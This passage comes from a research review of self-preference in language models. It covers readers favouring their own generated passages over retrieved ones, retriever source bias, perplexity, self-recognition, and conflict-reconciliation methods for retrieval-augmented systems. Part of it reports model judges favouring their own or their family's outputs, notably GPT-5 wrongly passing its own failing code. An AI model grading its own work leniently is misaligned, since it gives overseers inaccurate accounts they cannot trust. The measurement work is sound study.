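A reader's general habits can look like a preference about authorship. GPT-3.5, for example, leaned more towards GPT-4's passages (0.60) than GPT-4 itself did (0.56), but GPT-3.5 leans heavily towards everyone's passages. Żatuchin separates these effects with a simple model of the grid. For text by generator *i* and a choice by reader *j*:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[*i* = *j*] + e_ij

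Here μ is the overall average, a_i is how much all readers favour generator *i*'s text, and b_j is how much reader *j* favours generated text in general. γ applies only when the reader and the generator are the same model, so it measures a model's extra preference for its own text. The residual, e_ij, is the variation these terms don't explain.

The analysis then works as follows:

1. Take the average of the cells where a model reads its own text. For Tan and colleagues' unfiltered scores on Natural Questions, this is 0.595.
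2. Subtract the average of all the other cells, which is 0.447. The result is γ, or 0.148. The general effects cancel out because each row and each column contains exactly one own-text cell.
3. Shuffle the readers' names, so that, for example, GPT-4's choices count as Llama 2 7B's, and calculate the premium again. Four models allow 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 arrangements, including the true one.
4. Count the arrangements with a premium at least as large as the true one. Their share is the p-value.

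Of the 24 possible arrangements, only the true one reached 0.148, so p is 1/24, or 0.042. This is the lowest p-value the test can give for a four-by-four grid. The 95% interval runs from 0.001 to 0.296, so the premium could be almost zero or very large.

The evidence is weaker after the closed-book filter, which lowers the premium to 0.10. Swapping the names of the two Llama models then gives a slightly higher premium, so the p-value is 2/24, or 0.083.

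A preference for related models could account for most of the premium. These are the average scores on Natural Questions by the relationship between reader and generator:

| Questions | Own text | Other model in the same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closed-book filter | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.393 |
| After the filter | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.434 |

Text from a sibling model scores much closer to the reader's own text than to text from a different family. When Żatuchin adds a family term to the statistical model, the estimates are 0.163 for a sibling's text and 0.203 for the reader's own, both relative to text from the other family. The family term has a p-value of 0.17, and two families are too few to establish a general effect. Siblings may share mistaken beliefs as well as a writing style, so we can't tell from this grid whether their preference follows the beliefs or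 the style.

### Choosing products, papers and films

A larger grid comes from Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, who studied recommendations. Their five models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model wrote descriptions of items that people had already described, and each model then chose between a human description and a model's description of the same item, in both orders. The material was:

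- **Products:** 109 items from a shopping website. GPT-4 turned the human description into a plain list of features, and each model wrote a new description from the list.
- **Paper abstracts:** 100 scientific papers. The models wrote from the full text without its abstract, with an instruction to keep to about the same length.
- **Film summaries:** 250 films. The models had only the title and year.

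The models generally favoured the model-written descriptions. They chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. For GPT-4's abstracts, the figures were 78% for models and 61% for people, and for its film summaries they were 70% and 58%. For GPT-3.5's film summaries, the rates were nearly equal, at 56% for models and 57% for people. People also tended to favour GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so better writing may explain part of the models' preference there. The human comparison is preliminary, with 13 research assistants in total and six for each kind of material.

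Żatuchin rebuilt the three grids from the published counts, which cover 21,828 valid choices, and applied the same test. The names of five models can be arranged in 120 ways.

| Material | Chose own text | Chose other models' text | Own-model premium | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | 0.24 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | 0.74 |
| Film summaries | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | 0.07 |
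| All three together | – | – | +0.019 | 0.14 |

The five models clearly preferred model-written text to human-written text but showed no reliable extra preference for their own. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones between 77% and 95% of the time.

Żatuchin estimates that the combined test would have detected a moderate true premium of 0.05 in 97% of cases. It could easily have missed one below about 0.03.

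The premium of 0.148 in the conflict test isn't directly comparable with these figures, because DiffGR runs from −1 to 1 and a share of choices runs from 0 to 1. Halving the premium gives 7.4 percentage points of the decided cases. That is still well above 1.9 points, and an effect of this size would almost certainly have shown up in the recommendation data.

Żatuchin treats each pair of models as one observation. This is the safer choice because the results for a given pair vary about four times as much as random variation between choices would produce. In three runs, for example, GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's film summaries over human ones 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. A more conventional analysis, which treats the choices as individual trials and allows for repeated items, would have put the combined premium almost four standard errors above zero and reversed the conclusion about the recommendations.

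Position can also distort the results for a single pair. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position for 72% of the products with its own descriptions, which lowered its rate of choosing those descriptions from 83% to 63%. However, removing such choices did not change the average premium in the four cases where the data allowed a comparison.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. If all models favor the same text, a brand needs only one version of its web pages, so the finding has commercial value. Anyone can check the calculation against the published counts.

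Żatuchin attributes the different results of the two grids to the conflict test, in which the text a model wrote also reflects what it believes. This overlap is absent when both descriptions of a product draw on the same facts. The explanation fits the products and abstracts better than the films, which the models described from memory. The films also had the largest own-model premium, which would make sense if agreement with a model's own knowledge contributes to it, although the films' premium could be due to chance.

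The evidence on model families is similarly divided. In the recommendation data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no extra preference for each other's text, and Ross and colleagues found no family preference when models read rewritten documents. Studies that use models to judge answers do find a family preference. According to Żatuchin, Awuni and colleagues (2026) found that judges scored their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 points higher, even though no judge scored its own output. A judge decides which answer is better, so style can affect its choice more directly than it affects a model looking for a date or a name.

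### Familiar text as a rival explanation

A model could favour its own text without recognising it, simply because the text is easy for it to predict. Perplexity measures this. For a text of *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Tan and colleagues had the generator choose the most likely token at each step, so its passages should have very low perplexity when the same model scores them. They should also be fairly predictable for a related model with similar training.

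Familiarity would therefore produce the averages above, in which models prefer their own text most, text from a model in the same family slightly less, and text from another family less still. But Tan and colleagues did not measure the perplexity of the passages, so it is still a guess that familiarity explains the results of the conflict test.

The main evidence for the idea comes from *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024). They took 33,000 conversations in which people had compared two models' responses, and had eight models judge the same pairs. They measured self-preference as the gap between how often a judge agreed with people who preferred its response and how often it agreed with people who preferred the other one. GPT-4 had the largest gap, agreeing 94.5% of the time in the first case and 42.5% in the second.

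Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity in the six models that allowed it. Most of these judges favoured the response with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the judge had written one of the responses. Every judge's own responses had lower perplexity on average than other models' responses, so a preference for familiar text could produce self-preference as a side effect.

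The argument has two gaps. The researchers couldn't measure perplexity for two of the models, including GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference. Familiarity also doesn't always lead to self-preference. The judge oasst-pythia-12b, an early open model, favoured low-perplexity text and assigned lower perplexity to its own responses than to others', yet slightly undervalued its own.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also provides evidence against the familiarity explanation. In one experiment, the judges rated selections made by models, which removed differences in writing style, but each judge's own selections should still have been the most familiar to it. Self-preference was not significant after controlling for the quality of the selections and how strict each judge was.

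Self-preference can vary widely among recent models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models check answers against lists of requirements. For programming problems, a computer could verify whether each requirement was met. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own code had failed, compared with 1.9% for code from other model families, a ratio of about 20. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B, which wrongly passed its own code slightly less often than other families' code. On medical conversations, the ratios ranged only from 0.7 to 1.5.

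Low perplexity didn't fully explain the bias. For each of nine open judges, Pombal and colleagues divided the outputs it read into four groups by perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group, where all the text was familiar to the judge, the combined self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on the programming problems but close to 1 on the other two sets. Familiarity may therefore fully explain the bias in some tasks but not in others.

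GPT-5's leniency towards its own code could come from repeating a misunderstanding rather than from preferring its own style. A model that misunderstands a problem when it writes a program may misunderstand it in the same way when it checks the program. The same can happen when a model reads its own false passage in the conflict test.

There is less evidence that familiarity explains how models choose between passages. Chen and colleagues' readers showed little overall preference for the more predictable paraphrases, and Wan and colleagues found only a small link between perplexity and win-rate. If models generally preferred low-perplexity text, both studies should have found a larger effect.

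### Whether a reader can recognise its own passage

A model could also prefer its own text to other models' text because it recognizes the passage as its own and relies on it more. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes conflicting evidence on whether models can recognize their own text. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that models had some ability to do so, and that those better at it showed more self-preference. Davidson and colleagues (2024), using different prompts, found that models simply picked the answer they judged best.

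*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words, the same length as the passages in the conflict test, and 100 longer ones. When asked whether they had written a given short text, the models were right 82% of the time on average, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". When they had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model 94% of the time, although those families had written only 40% of the texts.

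The models' explanations often linked good writing with GPT and Claude. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) likewise found that self-recognition tests partly measure a model's tendency to attribute the better text to itself. This makes some of the evidence linking recognition to self-preference hard to interpret. In Pombal and colleagues' programming test, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognised as their own and 0.72 for outputs they didn't. A judge that rates a program highly might both attribute it to itself and pass it, without recognising it.

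Models may still respond to their own text without being able to identify it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by each other. Uncertainty was calculated as a sum over every token that could come next, and every model was least uncertain when reading its own answers. Llama 3.1 70B showed this effect even when the text appeared in the user's message, where a question-answering system would normally put a retrieved passage. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in the base version of Llama, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

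These results make it plausible that models, at least large ones, respond in some way to authorship in the conflict test. But becoming more certain about the next token isn't the same as trusting a passage, and G. and Lindsey didn't test which of two conflicting passages a model follows. They also traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the incoming text is, so what looks like recognition may partly be familiarity. When models had to report whether someone else had written part of their reply, they used a different mechanism, which became active only just before they gave their judgement. A model answering an ordinary factual question isn't prompted to consider who wrote each passage.

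### Telling the reader who wrote a passage

Researchers can use labels to test the effect of authorship without relying on recognition. *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (Abolghasemi, 2026) gives a fuller account of the citation experiments by Abolghasemi and colleagues. The table shows how often, in percent, readers cited the right document on Natural Questions. Only that document, out of ten, contained the answer. It was always a human original, while a model had rewritten the other nine.

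| Reader | No labels | Right document labelled human, others model | Right document labelled model, others human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 | 77.8 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 77.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 65.0 |

The labels affected each model differently. Compared with having no labels, Mistral cited the right document less often when it was labeled as model-written, and the human label didn't help. Llama 3 cited the right document more often with the human label and only slightly less often with the model label. GPT-4 improved with the human label and got worse with the model label.

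To check that the labels caused the difference, Abolghasemi also used ten documents of the same kind, either all human originals or all rewrites, and changed only the labels. The bias towards documents with a human label remained. Across all these comparisons, including those on MS MARCO, reversing the labels changed the precision or recall of the citations by 3 to 18 percentage points. Precision is the share of a reader's citations that are correct, and recall is the share of correct documents that it cites. The bias also remained when invented personal names replaced the human label, though it was usually smaller.

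These results provide little evidence about a reader's trust in its own writing, because the labels never named the reader as the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used labels that did, and they biased the judges' scores.

The labels changed the readers' citations much more than their answers. In the setting shown in the table, GPT-4's exact match score was 77.6% with the human label on the right document and 75.8% with the labels reversed, and Mistral's scores were almost identical. Unlike the passages in the conflict test, these documents didn't offer two competing answers. Labeling the generated passage in that test as model-written might make readers rely on it less, but we can't tell from these experiments whether enough of them would switch to the retrieved answer.

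## Evidence from whole systems: search rankings and combined passages

In a working system, the reader receives only the passages a retriever ranks highly. If the collection contains model-written text, some of those passages may also come from a model. Some retrievers make this more likely because they rank model-written text above human-written text of the same meaning, a tendency called source bias. Source bias is a useful comparison for the reader's preference because researchers can retrain a retriever on different text and see whether its rankings change.

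### The first report of source bias

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2023) first reported this bias. Its test collections pair each human-written passage with a Llama 2 rewrite that has the same meaning. Dense retrievers, which like DPR use neural networks to compare meaning, tended to rank the rewrite higher.

Dai and colleagues suggested that model-written text is easier to match with a question because its meaning is more focused and less noisy. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) instead argued that the bias arises because retrievers overrate predictable (low-perplexity) text. Later experiments don't fully support either explanation, and the causes seem to differ between keyword and dense retrievers.

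### Keyword retrievers follow the wording of the question

Keyword methods such as BM25 appeared to have the opposite bias, towards human text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, argue that these methods have no fixed bias and favour whichever text uses words in proportions closer to those of the questions. For query likelihood, a method that scores a document by how probable it makes the question's words, they derive a limit on the average score:

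average score ≤ −KL(P_Q ‖ P_D) + Σ P_Q(*w*) log P_Q(*w*)

P_Q(*w*) is how common the word *w* is in the questions, and P_D(*w*) is how common it is in the documents. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The last term depends only on the questions, so the limit is higher for documents whose vocabulary is closer to that of the questions. The average covers every pairing of a question with a document, including pairs where the document is irrelevant, so the formula can't predict which of two passages will rank first for a particular question.

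To test the idea, Huang, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3 8B rewrite the documents in eight datasets and GPT-4 rewrite the questions. The table gives BM25's preference on five of them, from −1 (model-written documents) to 1 (human-written documents):

| Dataset | Original questions | Questions reworded by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 0.346 | 0.194 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.179 | 0.012 |
| Natural Questions | 0.157 | 0.055 |
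| HotpotQA | 0.118 | −0.016 |
| SCIDOCS (scientific papers) | 0.042 | −0.035 |

Rewording the questions was enough to weaken or reverse the preference, since the documents were the same in both columns. Across four keyword methods, the preference correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with how much more closely the human documents' vocabulary matched that of the questions.

Huang, Chen and colleagues also used HC3, a dataset in which people and ChatGPT answered the same questions. All four keyword methods ranked the human answers higher on average, although ChatGPT also wrote its answers for the questions, as the generator did in the conflict test. This suggests that a person given the generator's task might have matched the question as closely as the generator did.

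### Dense retrievers acquire the preference in training

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point out that the dense retrievers in the original study had all been trained on MS MARCO, the set of real search queries. Xion and Nejdl took four retrievers that had not yet been trained on labelled questions and compared further training on different collections, including NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions, and Llama 2's rewrite of NQ320K.

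For each question in NQ320K, let *h* be the percentage of cases where the human version of the right passage ranked first, and *m* the percentage where the model's version did. The preference score is:

relative difference = 100 · (*h* − *m*) / ((*h* + *m*) / 2)

It runs from −200 (only the model's version ever ranks first) to 200 (only the human version does). Xion and Nejdl print the formula without halving the sum, but their figures match the version above. These are the scores on NQ320K:

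| Retriever | No labelled training | MS MARCO | Human NQ320K | Rewritten NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 | −49.7 |
| E5 | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 | −5.7 |
| AugTriever, first version | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 | +16.1 |
| AugTriever, second version | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 | −3.6 |

The last three columns are separate training runs from the same starting point. After training on the human passages, Contriever ranked the right human passage first for 41.7% of questions and its rewritten counterpart first for 14.6%. After training on the rewritten passages, it ranked the human passage first for 22.1% and the rewritten one first for 36.7%. The same retriever can therefore rank either kind of text higher, depending on its training. Some of the change could come from familiarity with particular passages, because the training and test questions draw on the same collection.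 On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, training on human text had no consistent effect.

Training on MS MARCO shifted rankings towards model-written text less "consistently" than Xion and Nejdl conclude. After training, seven of the eight combinations of retriever and dataset favoured such text, but three of the eight had started with a stronger preference for it and moved towards human text. The training also made E5 and both versions of AugTriever worse at finding the right passage. Contriever's results are the most reliable evidence, since its MS MARCO version was an established public one.

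Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, offer a reason why ordinary training data would have this effect. They compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on relevance labels, which mark the passages that answer each question, leaned towards model-written text on all 14 datasets, though not every result was statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences.

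In MS MARCO, passages with a relevance label tend to be more predictable than the rest and to use slightly more specific words. Model-written text differs from human text in the same two ways. Training teaches a retriever to score labelled passages above others, so it can learn to reward any trait that separates them:

score(*q*, *d*) ≈ match in meaning + reward for surface traits

Huang, Bi and colleagues tested this by changing which passages a retriever learned to score lower. One retriever trained against passages labelled as relevant to other questions, which therefore had much the same surface traits as the right answer. Its average preference score was only −0.023, on a scale from −1 to 1 where negative values mean a preference for model-written text. The score was −0.109 for a retriever trained only against unlabelled passages chosen to be hard to reject. The two sets of passages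 also differ in difficulty, and the first retriever was worse at retrieval, so surface traits may not explain the whole difference.

The second test left the training alone. Huang, Bi and colleagues estimated *n*, the average direction in which a passage's list of numbers *v* shifts when a model rewrites the passage, and removed that part:

*v′* = *v* − ⟨*v*, *n*⟩ *n*

This reduced the average bias of five retrievers to between 10% and 67% of its original size on five datasets. Retrievers therefore respond to something that rewriting changes, but perplexity captures very little of it. The correlation between perplexity and retrieval scores was between −0.02 and −0.03, which accounts for about a thousandth of the variation. Xion and Nejdl likewise found that retrievers scored the more predictable version higher only about half the time.

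### What rankings can tell us about readers

The keyword results fit the idea that similarity to the question makes a passage more likely to be chosen, but they are weak evidence that it has this effect on readers. A keyword retriever only calculates a form of similarity, and it scores each passage separately. A reader has to produce an answer and can compare what two passages claim.

The similarity explanation fits the dense retrievers less well. The surface traits that Huang, Bi and colleagues describe don't depend on the question, so a preference for them is closer to a preference for style. Readers don't seem to share it, since in the study by Chen and colleagues they showed little preference for paraphrases much like the rewritten documents in the source-bias studies.

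The effect of training is a better parallel. Wangsajaya and colleagues found that their readers relied more on word overlap as training progressed, much as retrievers learn surface traits from relevance labels.

Source bias can't have caused the results of the conflict test. The test's retrieved passages came from Wikipedia, so the retriever wasn't choosing between human-written and model-written versions. Replacing the retriever also barely changed the reader's preference.

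### Accuracy with both kinds of passage

A reader's preference for generated passages lowers accuracy only when those passages are wrong and the retrieved ones are right. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured the overall effect in *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5 32B write documents from its own knowledge and then answer from them. They used 500 examples from each of four datasets, including FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true, and ELI5, which asks for long explanations.

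The researchers tried eight styles of self-written document. The table shows results for one of them, which is loose and conversational, like a social media post. Scores for HotpotQA and ELI5 are F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, and scores for the other two datasets are exact match.

| Documents in the input | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | ELI5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
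| Wikipedia | 52.6 | 36.3 | 66.8 | 26.7 | 45.6 |
| Self-written | 56.6 | 38.7 | 83.8 | 26.4 | 51.4 |
| Both | 57.4 | 41.8 | 85.8 | 26.5 | 52.9 |
| Both, with Wikipedia restyled | 57.6 | 43.0 | 87.4 | 26.3 | 53.6 |

Adding self-written documents to Wikipedia raised the average score by 7.3 points, with about two-thirds of the gain coming from FEVER, while adding Wikipedia to self-written documents raised it by only 1.5. Self-written documents alone scored higher on average than Wikipedia in all eight styles, with averages between 49.3 and 51.6. The benefit depends on what the model knows, however, and documents written by smaller Qwen models did not reliably beat either Wikipedia or no documents.

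Li, Hu and colleagues restyled the Wikipedia text to match the self-written documents, which raised accuracy by 0.3 to 2.0 points in the three styles they tried. With 500 examples per set, gains this small could be due to chance. If mismatched style were a major reason readers neglect retrieved text, restyling should have helped more, though accuracy only indirectly measures which document a reader follows.

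Adding a generated passage to retrieved ones does not always help. *Astute RAG* gave four models ten passages from a Google search for each of about 1,000 questions, with and without a generated passage. The fourth column below shows the effect of adding that passage alone, and the last shows the results of the paper's full method. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | No passages | Retrieved | Retrieved and generated | Full method |
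|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| Mistral Large | 51.1 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 59.9 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40.2 | 48.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 |

Claude's answer without passages conflicted with its answer from retrieved passages on 19.2% of the questions. In these conflicts, the answer from retrieved passages was right 52.6% of the time and the answer from Claude's own knowledge 47.4%. Always trusting its own text would therefore have made Claude slightly less accurate than always trusting the retrieved passages, unlike GPT-4 in the conflict test. Choosing the right answer in every conflict would have raised Claude's accuracy to about 64.6%, nine points above retrieval alone.

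The effect of adding generated passages also depends on how much the two sources conflict. Zhang and colleagues grouped Natural Questions by how often a retrieved passage containing the answer met a generated passage without it:

conflict rate = (*N*ₐ / *N*) · (*M* − *M*ₐ) / *M*

Here *N* and *M* are the numbers of retrieved and generated passages, and *N*ₐ and *M*ₐ are the numbers of each that contain the answer. If eight of ten retrieved passages contain the answer and eight of ten generated ones don't, the rate is 0.64. On the 56% of questions with a rate below 0.1, adding generated passages raised exact match from 41.6% to 47.7%. On the 1.6% with a rate above 0.5, adding them lowered exact match from 61.8% to 56.6%.

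That loss lowers the overall score by less than a tenth of a point, so a hybrid system can look clearly better on average while getting worse at the questions its retriever had handled best. This matters more when the generator is often wrong where the corpus is right, which would be common for recent events or a company's private documents.

### Methods for reconciling the two sources

Zhang and colleagues designed their method, COMBO, to reduce these losses. It relies on the idea that an answer is more likely to be correct if both kinds of passage support it:

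1. One classifier estimates whether a retrieved passage contains the evidence needed to answer the question.
2. A second classifier estimates whether a generated passage agrees with that evidence.
3. A matching algorithm pairs each generated passage with a retrieved one so that the total agreement is as high as possible.
4. A reader trained on such pairs receives them with the most compatible first. Within each pair, the generated passage always comes before the retrieved one.

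To train the classifiers without human labels, the researchers added or removed passages and recorded whether a reader's answer changed from right to wrong. In a manual check of 150 pairs, the classifiers were right 78% of the time.

Compared with simply merging the passages, COMBO raised exact match from 52.7% to 54.2% on Natural Questions and from 74.2% to 74.6% on TriviaQA, with no gain on HotpotQA. On the questions with the most conflict, it recovered most of the loss, scoring 61.0%.

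The order within pairs mattered more than any other part of the method that Zhang and colleagues tested. Shuffling it lowered the score on Natural Questions by 1.5 points, while using a simpler matching algorithm lowered it by 0.7. They conclude that the reader learned to rely on the second passage, which was always the retrieved one, when the two conflicted. COMBO didn't rewrite the generated passages, so they were as complete and as close to the question as before. At least in a small trained reader, completeness and closeness to the question don't make errors inevitable if the reader can learn which source to trust.

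*Astute RAG* needs no training. The model is instructed to write a passage from memory only when it has something reliable to add, and Claude wrote one for about 69% of questions. The model then groups passages that agree, with each passage labeled as coming from memory or from a search. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses the most reliable one. When Claude's own answer conflicted with the retrieved one, this method chose correctly about 80% of the time.

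Several parts of the method could be responsible for the gain. Removing the source labels lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 59.2% to 58.6%, so knowing where a passage came from wasn't the main factor. Another method in the same comparison used no generated passages. It sampled several answers from the retrieved passages and chose the most consistent one. This raised Claude's accuracy to 58.7%, which was about half of the full gain over ordinary retrieval, but it used about three times as many tokens. None of the comparisons varied how similar the passages were to the question or how complete they were, so the results don't favour either explanation.

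Newer methods mostly address conflicts between retrieved text and the model's own knowledge:

- *TruthfulRAG* (2025) converts retrieved text into chains of linked facts and measures how each chain changes the model's uncertainty about its answer. It keeps chains that increase the uncertainty, since these may correct a mistaken belief.
- *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) assesses separately whether a passage is relevant and whether it is factually consistent, then adds learned signals to the prompt to guide the answer.
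- *ConflictRAG* (2026) uses a small classifier to look for contradictions and calls a language model only for some cases. It detects conflicts with 90.8% accuracy and cuts the cost by 62%.
- *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) monitors how much attention the model pays to the passages as it writes, and intervenes more strongly when attention is low.

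*Seeing through the Conflict* comes closest to the similarity explanation, because it treats a passage's relevance separately from its truth. *TruthfulRAG* counteracts the effect of a passage's agreement with the model's beliefs. That agreement seems to explain only a small part of the preference in the conflict test. TruthfulRAG's chains of facts also omit the original wording and any broken sentences, so an improvement could have several causes.

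In hybrid systems, the input includes both generated and retrieved passages. Methods that increase a model's attention to its input therefore don't help it choose between the two when they conflict.
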